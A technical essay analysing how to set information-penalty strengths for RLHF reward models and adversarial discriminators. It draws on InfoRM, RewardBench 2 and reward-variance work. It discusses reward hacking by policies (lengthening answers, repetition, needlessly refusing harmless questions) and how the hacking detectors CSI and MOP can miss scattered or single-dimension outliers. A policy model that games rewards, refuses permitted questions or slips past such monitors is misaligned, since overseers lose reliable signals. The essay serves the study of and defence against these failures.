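A fixed weight is harder to choose for an information penalty than for a gradient penalty, probably because only the information penalty has a threshold above which no signal remains. Suppose a discriminator's output is a small number c times some useful feature. The classification loss falls in proportion to c, while a penalty on the squared gradient grows in proportion to c², so some positive c lowers the total loss even when the weight is very large. For a nearly empty code whose mean is c times the feature, both the label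 information and the information cost grow in proportion to c². Using the code then lowers the total loss only if the weight β is below a threshold, which falls as the policy comes to resemble the expert. Rescaling the reward can amplify the weak signal left by a gradient penalty that is too strong, but it can't restore the signal lost when an information penalty is above its threshold.

### No budget for preference models yet

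No published language reward model trained on human preferences appears to use an information budget, though a brief search could easily miss one. Miao and colleagues describe InfoRM as, to their knowledge, the first work to connect the information bottleneck with RLHF. Their extended 2025 version keeps the fixed weight.

This gap limits every conclusion about which method is better. The evidence for budgets comes from discriminators, mostly in simulated control, while the evidence for fixed weights comes from language reward models. The running experiment doesn't show that a budget would improve InfoRM, whose training pairs stay fixed.

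A direct comparison would be more informative if the data changed. For example, β and a budget could be tuned on one preference dataset, then used unchanged on another with noisier labels. Repeated rounds of RLHF would be even closer to the adversarial case. In each round, annotators compare responses from the latest policy, and a new reward model trains on their choices. If the responses become more alike as the policy improves, the annotators' choices will be harder to predict, and a weight that worked in the first round could remove all information from the code in a later one.

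## What signal shows that the strength is right?

With either method, the developer has to choose one number, β for a fixed weight or I_c for an information budget. The training loss can't show which value is right, because a weaker penalty always allows a closer fit to the training pairs. The developer needs another measurement, which can range from a quick test of the reward model to a full reinforcement learning run for every value.

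### Accuracy on held-out preferences

The cheapest measurement is the share of unseen pairs on which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. In 2024, Miao and colleagues reported it for a standard reward model and for InfoRM:

| Test set | Standard | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 73.62% | 73.72% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 72.26% | 72.65% |
| AlpacaEval | 65.38% | 66.63% |
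| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 40.63% | 46.87% |

The training data came from the same source as the two Anthropic test sets. AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, come from other sources. InfoRM's advantage is tiny on the Anthropic sets and reaches 6.2 points on TruthfulQA.

The 2025 extension has the same pattern. Miao and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on four language models and four unfamiliar test sets, and InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 cases. The average gain was 2.7 points on TruthfulQA, 2.3 on RewardBench, 2.2 on HelpSteer and 0.7 on RM-Bench. On the familiar data, InfoRM was slightly better with the two Llama models and slightly worse with Mistral and Qwen.

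Accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs may not show the benefit of an information penalty, because both sets contain the same shortcuts. If the longer answer wins in 60% of the training pairs, it also wins in about 60% of the test pairs, so a reward model that relies on length gains accuracy on both. The shortcut fails only later, when the policy lengthens its answers without improving them.

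Accuracy on familiar data can still show that a penalty is too strong, because it drops towards 50% as the code loses information. The test should use the same noisy codes as the policy's reward. Suppose a very large β shrinks the means of the codes a hundredfold without changing their order. With a roughly linear decoder, scores computed from the means would still rank every pair as before, but scores computed from the noisy codes would be close to random.

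The published accuracies compare InfoRM at one setting of β with a reward model that has no penalty, so they don't show whether a β of 0.1 would give higher accuracy than 0.01 or 0.5.

### Do benchmark scores predict the policy?

Public benchmarks are a convenient source of unfamiliar data, and several groups have tested whether a reward model that scores high on them leads to a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations and not used in earlier tests. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

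The first test covered 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. With 16 answers per prompt and seven sets of tasks, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

The relation was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one starting policy with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks, and training with most decent reward models raised that average to around 60. Among reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5, a higher score made little further difference. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of language models, even for reward models with top scores.

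This mismatch should not affect a comparison of β values, because InfoRM starts from the same language model as the policy. A more serious problem is that Malik and colleagues report each policy's best intermediate checkpoint. This is reasonable for measuring what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline late in training, which an information penalty should prevent. Two values of β could produce equally good best checkpoints but very different final ones.

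InfoRM's results suggest that benchmarks fail to measure much of the effect. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM gained only 3.8 points on RewardBench, but when GPT-4 compared the resulting policies on Anthropic-Helpful, the one trained on InfoRM won 58.5% of the time and lost 13.9%.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the spread of the scores. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that the variance of the rewards for a policy's answers affects training too. A larger β tends to reduce that variance, so two reward models with equal accuracy may train a policy at different speeds unless the software rescales the rewards.

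Other studies also find that reward models' benchmark scores agree better with the results of best-of-N sampling than with those of reinforcement learning. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher scores produced larger best-of-N gains on code and mathematics. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top models' RewardBench scores and RLHF results.

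*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on three benchmarks with how they rank after reinforcement learning. The rank correlations are 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are weak evidence either way because they appear to come from only six reward models. All three are odd multiples of 1/35, as expected for a ranking of six, and a rank correlation across six models must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

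### A simulated human

In simulation, researchers can check for overoptimisation directly, because the gold reward model that labelled the training pairs can also score every checkpoint, without annotators or calls to GPT-4. Miao and colleagues built their simulation from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for testing RLHF methods, using a gold model with seven billion parameters and proxy reward models with at most 1.4 billion.

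A developer could tune β by training a proxy and a policy for each candidate value and keeping the value with the highest final gold score. Miao and colleagues used the simulation to compare reward models and to vary the policy KL penalty, but they swept β on real preference data.

The method's main weakness is that the gold model is also a network trained on preferences, and may have learned some of the same shortcuts as the proxy. If both models reward length for its own sake, the proxy will look accurate, and the β chosen from the simulation may be too small.

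Simulated labels are more consistent than human ones, which raises the largest β at which the code still carries information. A β tuned on simulated pairs with 25% of the labels flipped suits real data only if human labels are about as noisy.

### Win rates from a judge

On real data, Miao and colleagues compared β values using GPT-4 win rates on Anthropic-Harmless, which they also used for some of the paper's main results. The main results use the test split, but they don't say which split they used for the β study, so the prompts may overlap.

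If a developer picks the best setting and reports its score on the prompts used to pick it, the score will be too high on average, because the setting won partly by luck. Suppose several settings are equally good, and each win rate has an independent standard error of 1.9 points, roughly what 500 comparisons would give. The highest of three win rates will overstate the true rate by about 1.6 points on average, and the highest of nine by about 2.8 points. Miao and colleagues considered nine combinations of β and code dimension. Judging every setting on the same prompts reduces this bias, because the settings then share much of the luck.

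A bias of this size cannot explain InfoRM's lead over the standard reward model. On Anthropic-Harmless, the InfoRM policy won 54.2% of the comparisons and lost 13.3%. Miao and colleagues also tuned the learning rates and KL penalties of competing methods, and their main table uses the settings that did best against InfoRM, which favours the competitors.

The lead over WARM, a method that averages the weights of several reward models, depends heavily on the prompts:

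| Prompts | InfoRM wins | WARM wins |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Harmless | 49.3% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic-Helpful | 41.1% | 25.5% |
| AlpacaFarm | 30.3% | 29.2% |

InfoRM did best on the dataset used to compare β values and had almost no lead on AlpacaFarm, which was not part of the training data. Choosing β on the first dataset may explain a little of this difference. A likelier cause is that prompts about harm lead to more reward hacking, as Miao and colleagues observed in 2025, so there is more for the penalty to prevent. A β tuned on such prompts may therefore not be the best one for ordinary instructions.

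β = 0.1 also did best in a second sweep in 2025, on Anthropic-Helpful with Llama2-7B, so the first result is less likely to have been luck. But GPT-4 judged both sweeps, so any preference that GPT-4 has and people lack could have influenced both, and more prompts would not remove that error. Miao and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions to GPT-4 affects the win rates. It would be safer to tune β on one set of prompts, report results on another, and use people or a different judge for the final comparison.

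### The Cluster Separation Index

Running a judge on every checkpoint is expensive, so Miao and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the latent code. They had GPT-4 mark responses that were repetitive, off topic or needlessly cautious. Most of these hacked responses had codes far from those of the starting model's responses. The Cluster Separation Index (CSI), from the 2024 paper, measures this distance as follows:

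1. Encode the policy's responses and group the codes with DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters from points with enough close neighbours.
2. Find the centre of each cluster and its distance dᵢ to the nearest code of a response from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, |Cᵢ|, and add up the results:

CSI = Σᵢ |Cᵢ| dᵢ

For example, suppose 950 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 from the starting model's codes and 50 form another at a distance of 8. CSI is then 95 + 400 = 495, and most of it comes from the 50 outliers.

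On Anthropic-Helpful, when the policy trained on the standard reward model, CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high. It remained much lower when the policy trained on InfoRM. CSI was computed from InfoRM's codes in both cases, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses.

CSI can also indicate when to stop training. After evaluation t, the stopping rule divides the change Δₜ = |CSIₜ − CSIₜ₋₁| by the average of all earlier changes. If the ratio exceeds 10, training stops.

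This rule detects jumps well but gradual growth poorly. If CSI rises by the same amount each time, the ratio stays at 1. Even if CSI doubles each time, the ratio does not exceed 10 until the eleventh evaluation, when CSI is 2,048 times its starting value. The rule also ignores the sign of the change, so a sudden fall can trigger it.

CSI may also miss scattered outliers. In standard software, DBSCAN gives all points without enough close neighbours the same label, and the published pseudocode treats them as one cluster. Fifty outliers in one direction and fifty in the opposite direction would then have their centre near the ordinary responses and add almost nothing to CSI.

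### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

The 2025 paper uses a statistical test instead. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses whose codes are improbably far from those of the starting model. Let μ be the mean of the starting model's codes and Σ their covariance matrix. For a response with code s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

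This measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between dimensions. If the starting model's codes are Gaussian, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has dimensions. The test flags a response if fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would have a d² at least as large.

With 128 dimensions, d² averages 128 for ordinary responses, and the test flags those above about 168. It therefore flags 1% of ordinary responses, so a MOP of 1% is not a sign of reward hacking. The threshold corresponds to a distance of about 13, which is not far above the typical distance of 11.3.

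A test on all 128 dimensions can miss a shift in one of them. Suppose hacked responses are shifted by 4 standard deviations in a single dimension and are otherwise ordinary. A test on that dimension alone would flag about 92% of them, but the test on all 128 would flag about 9%.

The 1% false-alarm rate also assumes that μ and Σ are known exactly. If they are estimated from 1,000 responses, the same threshold flags about 14% of new ordinary responses, because that is too few to estimate a 128 × 128 covariance matrix well. Miao and colleagues apply a mapping that preserves local differences between codes, and a filter that keeps only samples in a high-probability region so that the codes are closer to Gaussian. Both steps can change the false-alarm rate. A developer can measure the actual rate by computing MOP on fresh responses from the starting model, then judge the policy's MOP against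 that baseline.

Miao and colleagues also compared distance measures on AlpacaFarm with Llama2-7B. Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from ordinary ones, while Euclidean distance, which CSI uses, left a large overlap between the two.

### Comparing one β with another

Both indicators are harder to use for choosing β than for monitoring a single run, because each β produces a different encoder. A larger β pulls the means of the codes towards zero, which can shorten the raw distances and so lower CSI even if the policy behaves the same. The stopping rule avoids this problem because it compares changes within one run.

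The rescaling in MOP solves only part of the problem. If every code shrank by half, noise included, d² would stay the same. But a larger β shrinks the means and increases the noise. The following example has one dimension, and the hacked response's mean is always five times the ordinary spread of means:

| | Smaller β | Larger β |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ordinary means | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.6 | 0.98 |
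| Total standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the hacked response | 4 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance of that mean, noise included in Σ | 4 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance using means only | 5 | 5 |

The published definition of MOP uses noisy codes, so a larger β can lower MOP without any change in behaviour. Using only the means of the codes to compute the distance would correct for this, at least in the example.

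MOP is lowest when the code is empty, because all responses then have the same distribution of codes. But an empty code also leaves the policy with no reward to learn from. MOP can therefore show that β is too small, but not that it is too large.

Miao and colleagues also use MOP this way in the 2025 appendix. With Llama2-7B on Anthropic-Helpful, MOP rose sharply late in training when β was below 0.1, and they saw no reward hacking at 0.1 or above. They recommend 0.1 rather than a higher value to avoid losing useful information. The upper limit on β must come from another signal, such as held-out accuracy, which could provide it with little extra work.

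Some evidence suggests that shrinking codes are not the whole explanation. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that CSI was lowest at the β with the best win rate. If they also plotted CSI for larger values of β, shrinkage alone would have made it lowest at the largest value. A fairer comparison would use a single InfoRM model to encode every policy's responses, as they already do for policies trained on other reward models.

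MOP has also been useful for early stopping. With Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, stopping by MOP gave a policy trained on a standard reward model a higher win rate than a policy KL penalty did. But a low MOP means only that the policy's responses resemble the starting model's, which would also be true if the policy had learned nothing. A low MOP is even weaker evidence for policies trained with the 2025 paper's additional penalty, because that penalty directly reduces the same Mahalanobis distance.

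### Signals for an information budget

A discriminator provides some signals during training with almost no extra computation, the most obvious being its accuracy. If accuracy stays near 100%, the budget is probably too loose to help the policy. Accuracy near 50% can mean either that the policy matches the expert or that the code carries no information.

When a classifier trained with a penalty can't separate expert from policy, the policy may have succeeded, or the classifier's encoding may be missing a real difference. To find out which, a developer can train a second classifier without a penalty on the same states. If it also fails, the policy has probably succeeded. If it separates them easily, the first classifier's encoding is missing a real difference. That difference may still be irrelevant to the skill, such as a visual detail in a video, so the developer has to check what the second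 classifier relies on.

The measured information cost is useful alongside the multiplier:

| Information cost | Multiplier | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above the budget | rising | the penalty has not caught up |
| At the budget | steady, above zero | training is enforcing the budget |
| Well below the budget | above zero | the penalty is too strong for now |
| Below the budget | zero | the budget does not restrict the discriminator |

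If the information term stays at the budget, the multiplier is working, but the budget may still be wrong, because the multiplier can hold the term at 0.05 nats as well as at 0.5. With a fixed weight, the term is more informative about the setting. A value near zero means that the code has collapsed. A value far above 0.69 nats per state means that most of it does not come from information about the expert-or-policy label, since a two-way label contains at most 0.69 nats.

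A more demanding test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it in a changed environment, as Peng and colleagues did with mirrored mazes. A good return suggests that the reward has kept the goal and dropped details of the original setting. The test requires a known true return and a full training run for every budget, and the results can be noisy. In the harder maze, the standard deviation over five runs with an information budget was 38.7, so the mean returns of two budgets with that much variation would have to differ by about 50 points to be convincingly different. A developer who selects the budget by its return in one changed maze needs another maze for the final test, for the same reason that a developer who tunes β with a judge needs fresh prompts.

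The simulation in the 2024 InfoRM paper includes a similar test for language models. Miao and colleagues trained reward models on AlpacaFarm, then used them to train policies on instructions from either AlpacaFarm or Flan, a different collection. On Flan, the gold score was relatively stable for the policy trained with InfoRM but fell considerably for the policy trained with the standard reward model. Repeating this test at several values of β would show which penalty strength gives a reward that still works on new prompts.

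## How does the strength trade reward fidelity against policy stability?

If the information penalty is too weak, the reward model keeps features that the policy can exploit. If it is too strong, the reward model loses distinctions that people care about, and its scores become too similar or too noisy to train a policy quickly. Up to a point, a stronger penalty can improve both fidelity and stability, because the shortcuts it removes are also features the policy could exploit. Beyond that point, the policy may be stable only because the reward gives it little to learn from.

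### What a weak penalty leaves in the reward

A shortcut that hardly affects predictions on the labelled pairs can matter much more during reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 tokens. When two responses differ by 50 tokens, length moves the predicted preference for the longer one from 50% to 52.5%. But a policy that lengthens its answers by 400 tokens gains 0.8 points, which moves the prediction to 69%. Adding words is much easier than improving an answer, so the policy is likely to find this gain early.

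In 2024, Miao and colleagues tracked average response length on a dozen datasets and found that policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained on a standard reward model. They also describe another shortcut, in which policies trained on data with many harmful prompts learn to refuse harmless questions too. InfoRM made this less common. A policy that has learned little also keeps its answers short, so length alone would be weak evidence of a better reward. But the InfoRM policies also won more comparisons, so slow learning cannot fully explain their shorter answers.

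A simulation by Miao and colleagues shows the effect on stability more directly. The policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. It wrote two responses to each of about 20,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. Miao and colleagues trained the proxy reward models on these choices, once with all labels intact and once with 25% reversed. They then trained each policy on 20,000 other instructions and used the gold model to score its progress.

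The wrong labels made overoptimisation of the standard reward model much worse. With InfoRM, the proxy and gold scores kept rising with or without the wrong labels. When the data included wrong labels, adding the information penalty improved the final gold score more than using a larger reward model did, across sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. InfoRM also improved with size, so the penalty and a larger model can work together.

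These runs compare one tuned penalty with no penalty. They are good evidence that a penalty can prevent overoptimisation, but they don't show how the gold score changes as β rises.

### How a strong penalty slows learning

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this using reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives the policy's own responses to a prompt. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, changing their probabilities hardly changes the average reward, so the gradient is close to zero. The paper proves that the higher-order derivatives are small too, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly once training starts.

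The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. It grows slowly as variance falls, and an eightfold drop only doubles it. Because the bound is a minimum, actual training may take much longer.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models, treating a larger reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models ranked all responses in the same order as the true reward but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

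| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the starting policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. This analysis probably covers only six reward models, one of them compressed on purpose, so the exact correlations matter less than the slow progress with the compressed reward.

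Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a separate test, one public reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in the true reward. If an information penalty removes shortcuts but also lowers variance, the best β should depend on the length of training, with a stronger penalty for longer runs because the policy has more time to find shortcuts.

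Razin and colleagues did not test information penalties, but the Gaussian code gives an idea of their effect. If the code describes a single Gaussian feature at a cost of R nats and the decoder is linear, the share of the reward's variance that depends on the response is

1 − e^(−2R)

At 1.1 nats, 89% of the reward variance is useful, and the rest is noise from the code. At 0.05 nats, the useful share is 10%. If the software rescales the rewards so that their total variance is always 1, going from 1.1 to 0.05 nats cuts the useful variance by a factor of nine and about doubles the lower bound on training time. The noise also makes each gradient estimate less reliable, which the bound does not account for.

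Total reward variance is misleading for a noisy reward model, because it can look adequate when most of it is noise. A better check is to score the same responses twice with fresh noise. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the share of variance that depends on the response. If that share is low, the software can compute rewards from the means of the codes, as Peng and colleagues did for imitation, and then rescale those rewards. This removes the noise but cannot recover a feature that the code has dropped.

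Reward variance may also explain why large fixed weights sped up early learning in the running experiment of Peng and colleagues. A discriminator that perfectly separates expert and policy gives nearly all the policy's states the same low score, so reward variance starts near zero. A moderate penalty makes the separation less sharp and spreads those scores out, while a very strong one makes them all alike again. Reward variance can therefore be low when β is either very small or very large. A preference model usually distinguishes between the policy's responses even without a penalty, so raising β from zero to a moderate value has less room to increase its reward variance.

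### When a rare flaw disappears from the reward

Suppose a serious flaw, such as a dangerous dose in a medical answer, decides 2% of comparisons, and the rest are coin flips. In one pair in a hundred the first response has the flaw, in another the second has it, and in the other 98 neither does. Encoding this fully costs

−0.98 ln 0.98 − 2 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.112 nats

Full encoding yields 0.02 × ln 2, or 0.0139 nats, of information about the label. This is 0.124 times the total information encoded, so full encoding lowers the total loss at β = 0.1 but raises it at β = 0.15. A code that flags only a few of the flawed pairs can lower the loss up to β = ln 2 / ln 100, just above 0.15, beyond which no code does.

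If the reward model lost its information about the flaw, its held-out accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, because it would guess on 2% of pairs instead of getting them right. The damage to the policy could be much greater, because the reward would no longer discourage the flaw. If flawed answers also tend to sound more confident and the reward favours confidence, training would make the flaw more common.

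Rarity itself matters less than one might expect, because a rare feature also takes little information to encode:

| Share of comparisons the flaw decides | Cost of full encoding | Label information | Largest β at which it lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.639 nats | 0.139 nats | 0.22 |
| 2% | 0.112 nats | 0.0139 nats | 0.12 |
| 0.2% | 0.0158 nats | 0.00139 nats | 0.088 |
| 0.02% | 0.00204 nats | 0.000139 nats | 0.068 |

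Unreliable labels do far more harm. If annotators miss the 2% flaw half the time and guess when they do, the label information falls to 0.0026 nats, but fully encoding the flaw still takes 0.112 nats. The largest β that allows full encoding drops from 0.12 to 0.023. Repeating the affected pairs ten times in the training data would raise it only to about 0.04. For a serious flaw, asking annotators to check for it explicitly is better than collecting more examples with careless labels.

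The penalty also doesn't depend on how serious a flaw is. A dangerous dose and a spelling mistake have the same limit on β if they determine the same share of comparisons with the same reliability. To treat them differently, a developer has to give some pairs more weight in the loss or train a separate model for the dangerous cases.

Preferences held by a minority are lost even more easily. Suppose a share s of annotators always choose the more formal answer and everyone else is indifferent to formality. If formality differs in every pair, the label favors the more formal answer with probability ½ + s/2, so the reward model treats a strong preference in a few people as a weak preference in everyone. The squared correlation is s², and the code drops formality once β exceeds that value. At β = 0.1, it drops a preference held by 30% of annotators (s² = 0.09), even though that preference affects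 far more comparisons than the rare flaw, which survives.

With an information budget, whether the code keeps the rare flaw depends on the other features. The following figures use the earlier Gaussian example and assume that its information and the flaw's are roughly additive. When the squared correlation between the main feature and the label is 0.5, a budget of 0.5 nats has a matching weight of 0.27, and the code drops the flaw. To keep it, the developer would have to raise the budget to about 1.1 nats. With noisier labels and a squared correlation of 0.2, the main feature gains less from each nat, so the matching weight for the 0.5-nat budget falls to about 0.10 and the code keeps the flaw. Cleaner labels for ordinary quality can therefore cause the code to drop a rare flaw when the budget is fixed.

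These limits apply to mutual information and an ideal encoder. A Gaussian code incurs at least as large a penalty, so its limits are the same or lower. But if InfoRM's software averages the KL over 128 dimensions, as its results suggest, its nominal β of 0.1 is effectively 0.0008, which would preserve every feature in these examples. To test whether the reward still penalizes a rare flaw, a developer can add the flaw to good responses and measure how far the score falls.

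### How a policy KL penalty can hide a bad β

The policy KL penalty limits the damage from a bad reward without improving the reward. For a penalty with weight λ, the best possible policy gives a response y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/λ )

where π₀ is the starting policy. If a feature is normally distributed among the starting policy's responses and adds a points to the reward per standard deviation, its average shifts by a/λ standard deviations. Lowering λ increases the shift in quality and the shift in length by the same factor, so λ controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

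As an example, compare two reward models that both give 1 point per standard deviation of quality. The first, trained with too small a β, also gives 0.5 points per standard deviation of length, while the second gives only 0.1. Suppose the true gain is the shift in quality minus the square of the shift in length:

| λ | True gain, length worth 0.5 | True gain, length worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
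| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | −1.25 | 4.75 |

At λ = 2, the two reward models look almost equally good, so a developer might conclude that β hardly matters. The first model works best at λ = 0.5, but the second achieves only a small part of its possible gain at that setting. Tuning β while λ is large can therefore hide the benefit of a better reward model, and this is more likely if the developer first tunes λ on a poor reward model.

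In 2024, Miao and colleagues varied λ for the standard reward model on real preference data and compared each resulting policy with an InfoRM policy. The table gives InfoRM's lead in percentage points, calculated as its win rate minus its loss rate as judged by GPT-4. A smaller lead means the standard reward model did better.

| λ for the standard reward model | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm |
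|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 42.5 | 40.9 | 21.6 |
| 0.0001 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 18.8 |
| 0.001 | 29.5 | 32.9 | 12.2 |
| 0.01 | 38.3 | 40.2 | 21.0 |
| 0.05 | 48.5 | 43.2 | 23.1 |
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 49.0 | 22.4 |

The standard reward model did best at λ = 0.001 on all three sets of prompts, and at 0.05 or above it did worse than with no KL penalty. In a separate sweep in the simulation, with 25% of the labels wrong, performance also fell once λ exceeded 0.001. Even at its best setting, the standard reward model did clearly worse than InfoRM.

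The learning rate mattered at least as much as λ. At λ = 0.001, cutting the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ increased InfoRM's lead on Anthropic-Helpful from 29.5 to 52.3 points, more than any change in λ did. If the software sums the KL over a whole response, a λ of 0.001 restrains the policy very little, because a gain of one reward point offsets the penalty for 1,000 nats of KL. In these runs, the small learning rate and the limited amount of training probably restrained the policy more than the KL penalty did.

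The 2025 results show clearly that a policy KL penalty can make up for a poorer reward on some prompts. On Anthropic-Helpful, the InfoRM policy beat the policy trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty by at least 47 points on all four language models. On Anthropic-Harmless, however, InfoRM led by only 6.5 points with Llama2-7B and 4.7 with Mistral-7B, and trailed by 2.2 with Llama3-8B and 8.1 with Qwen2.5-7B. It also trailed with Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of harmful prompts. Miao and colleagues describe InfoRM as consistently better than existing reward models, which is true of their comparisons without a KL penalty. The smaller deficits may be chance, but a developer who tested only on harmful prompts with a tuned λ could easily conclude that the information penalty was useless.

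The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling all rewards changes the policy in the same way as halving λ. A larger β tends to bring the scores closer together, so reward models with different β move the policy by different amounts at the same λ. A fairer test compares the policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reach a given true reward at a lower KL, so this comparison can reveal differences in fidelity that don't show up in final scores at a single λ.

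### Holding the policy to a KL target

An adaptive controller makes such comparisons easier by adjusting λ to keep the policy near a chosen KL. It can use the same dual-ascent rule as an information budget, applied to the policy KL instead. Training starts with a policy KL of zero, so λ can start at zero and rise only when the KL exceeds the target. If the rewards double, the controller settles at twice the λ and the policy moves just as far, whereas a fixed λ would have to be retuned.

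The target still has to match the quality of the reward. In the example with two reward models, the best policy under the model that overvalues length is 2.5 nats from the starting policy, while the policy trained on the other model keeps improving far beyond that distance. A controller set to 2.5 nats would make both policies stable but leave most of the better reward model's value unused. It also would not reveal that β was wrong, because the KL measures how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved. The two 2025 papers discussed here both keep λ fixed, with Razin and colleagues treating it as a constant in their objective and Miao and colleagues tuning it by hand.

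### A penalty on unusual codes

The 2025 extension of InfoRM adds a different restraint on the policy, called Information Bottleneck Latent regularisation (IBL). It penalises responses whose latent codes lie far from those of the starting model. The policy then maximises the average of

r(x) − γ d(x)

where d(x) is the Mahalanobis distance of the response's code from the starting model's codes, as in MOP, and γ is a fixed weight. The software computes the mean and covariance of the starting model's codes once, before reinforcement learning starts.

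A policy KL penalty acts on token probabilities, so it penalises new wording whether the answer is helpful or an exploit. IBL permits new wording if the code stays in its usual region. This should give the policy more freedom, provided the code contains the features that matter. If β has removed a rare flaw from the code, IBL cannot detect it either, and gives responses with and without the flaw the same penalty.

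The comparisons of IBL with the policy KL penalty fit this account. The table shows the lead of InfoRM with IBL, measured as wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Language model | Over InfoRM alone, Helpful | Over InfoRM alone, Harmless | Over InfoRM with KL, Helpful | Over InfoRM with KL, Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.0 | 22.9 | 44.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.0 | 25.7 | 45.6 | 6.0 |
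| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 21.7 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 15.2 | 34.2 | 4.1 |

The pattern was similar on the other two sets of prompts. AlpacaFarm resembled Anthropic-Helpful, with leads of 1 to 13 points over InfoRM alone and 22 to 39 points over InfoRM with KL. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the leads were 18 to 25 points over InfoRM alone and 4 to 12 points over InfoRM with KL.

IBL helped most where the information penalty had not been enough. Miao and colleagues found no reward hacking by the InfoRM policies on the helpful prompts, but the policies' win rate on Anthropic-Harmless still declined somewhat late in training. The policy KL penalty seems to have helped InfoRM on the harmful prompts but hurt it badly on the helpful ones. Unlike IBL, the KL penalty may have required a compromise, because each policy trained with a single λ on a roughly equal mix of both kinds of prompt, and a value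 strong enough for one kind may have been too strong for the other.

When Miao and colleagues changed the mix to two helpful prompts for every harmful one, reward hacking became less likely and IBL helped less. InfoRM with IBL led InfoRM alone by 2.3 points on Anthropic-Helpful and 8.7 on Anthropic-Harmless. IBL also shortened the responses further, which suggests that some reliance on length remained after the information penalty.

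The 2025 paper doesn't test whether a stronger information penalty (a larger β) could have removed the remaining reward hacking without IBL, because its sweep of β used helpful prompts and its sweep of γ used harmful ones. In the 2024 sweep on Anthropic-Harmless, the win rate was slightly lower at β = 0.5 than at 0.1. A larger β therefore seems unlikely to have removed the remaining hacking, although the difference in win rate was small enough to be chance.

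### What γ controls

IBL adds a second strength, γ, to tune. In the sweep with Llama2-7B on Anthropic-Harmless, the win rate was highest at γ = 0.1. MOP stayed low at 0.1 and above but rose at smaller values, a sign of reward hacking. Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 because a larger γ leaves the policy less room to explore. They also used 0.1 in their main experiments, where it was the largest candidate they list.

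The best β was also 0.1, but the two values are unrelated because they have different units. β is the weight on nats of information relative to nats of prediction loss, while γ is in reward points per standard deviation. If someone doubles the rewards, γ must double too.

With 128 dimensions, a shift of 4 standard deviations in one direction raises the typical distance only from 11.3 to 12.0, which raises the penalty by 0.07 points at γ = 0.1. A response has to shift by about 18 standard deviations to raise the penalty by a full point. IBL therefore barely discourages small movements in the code and mostly affects extreme outliers.

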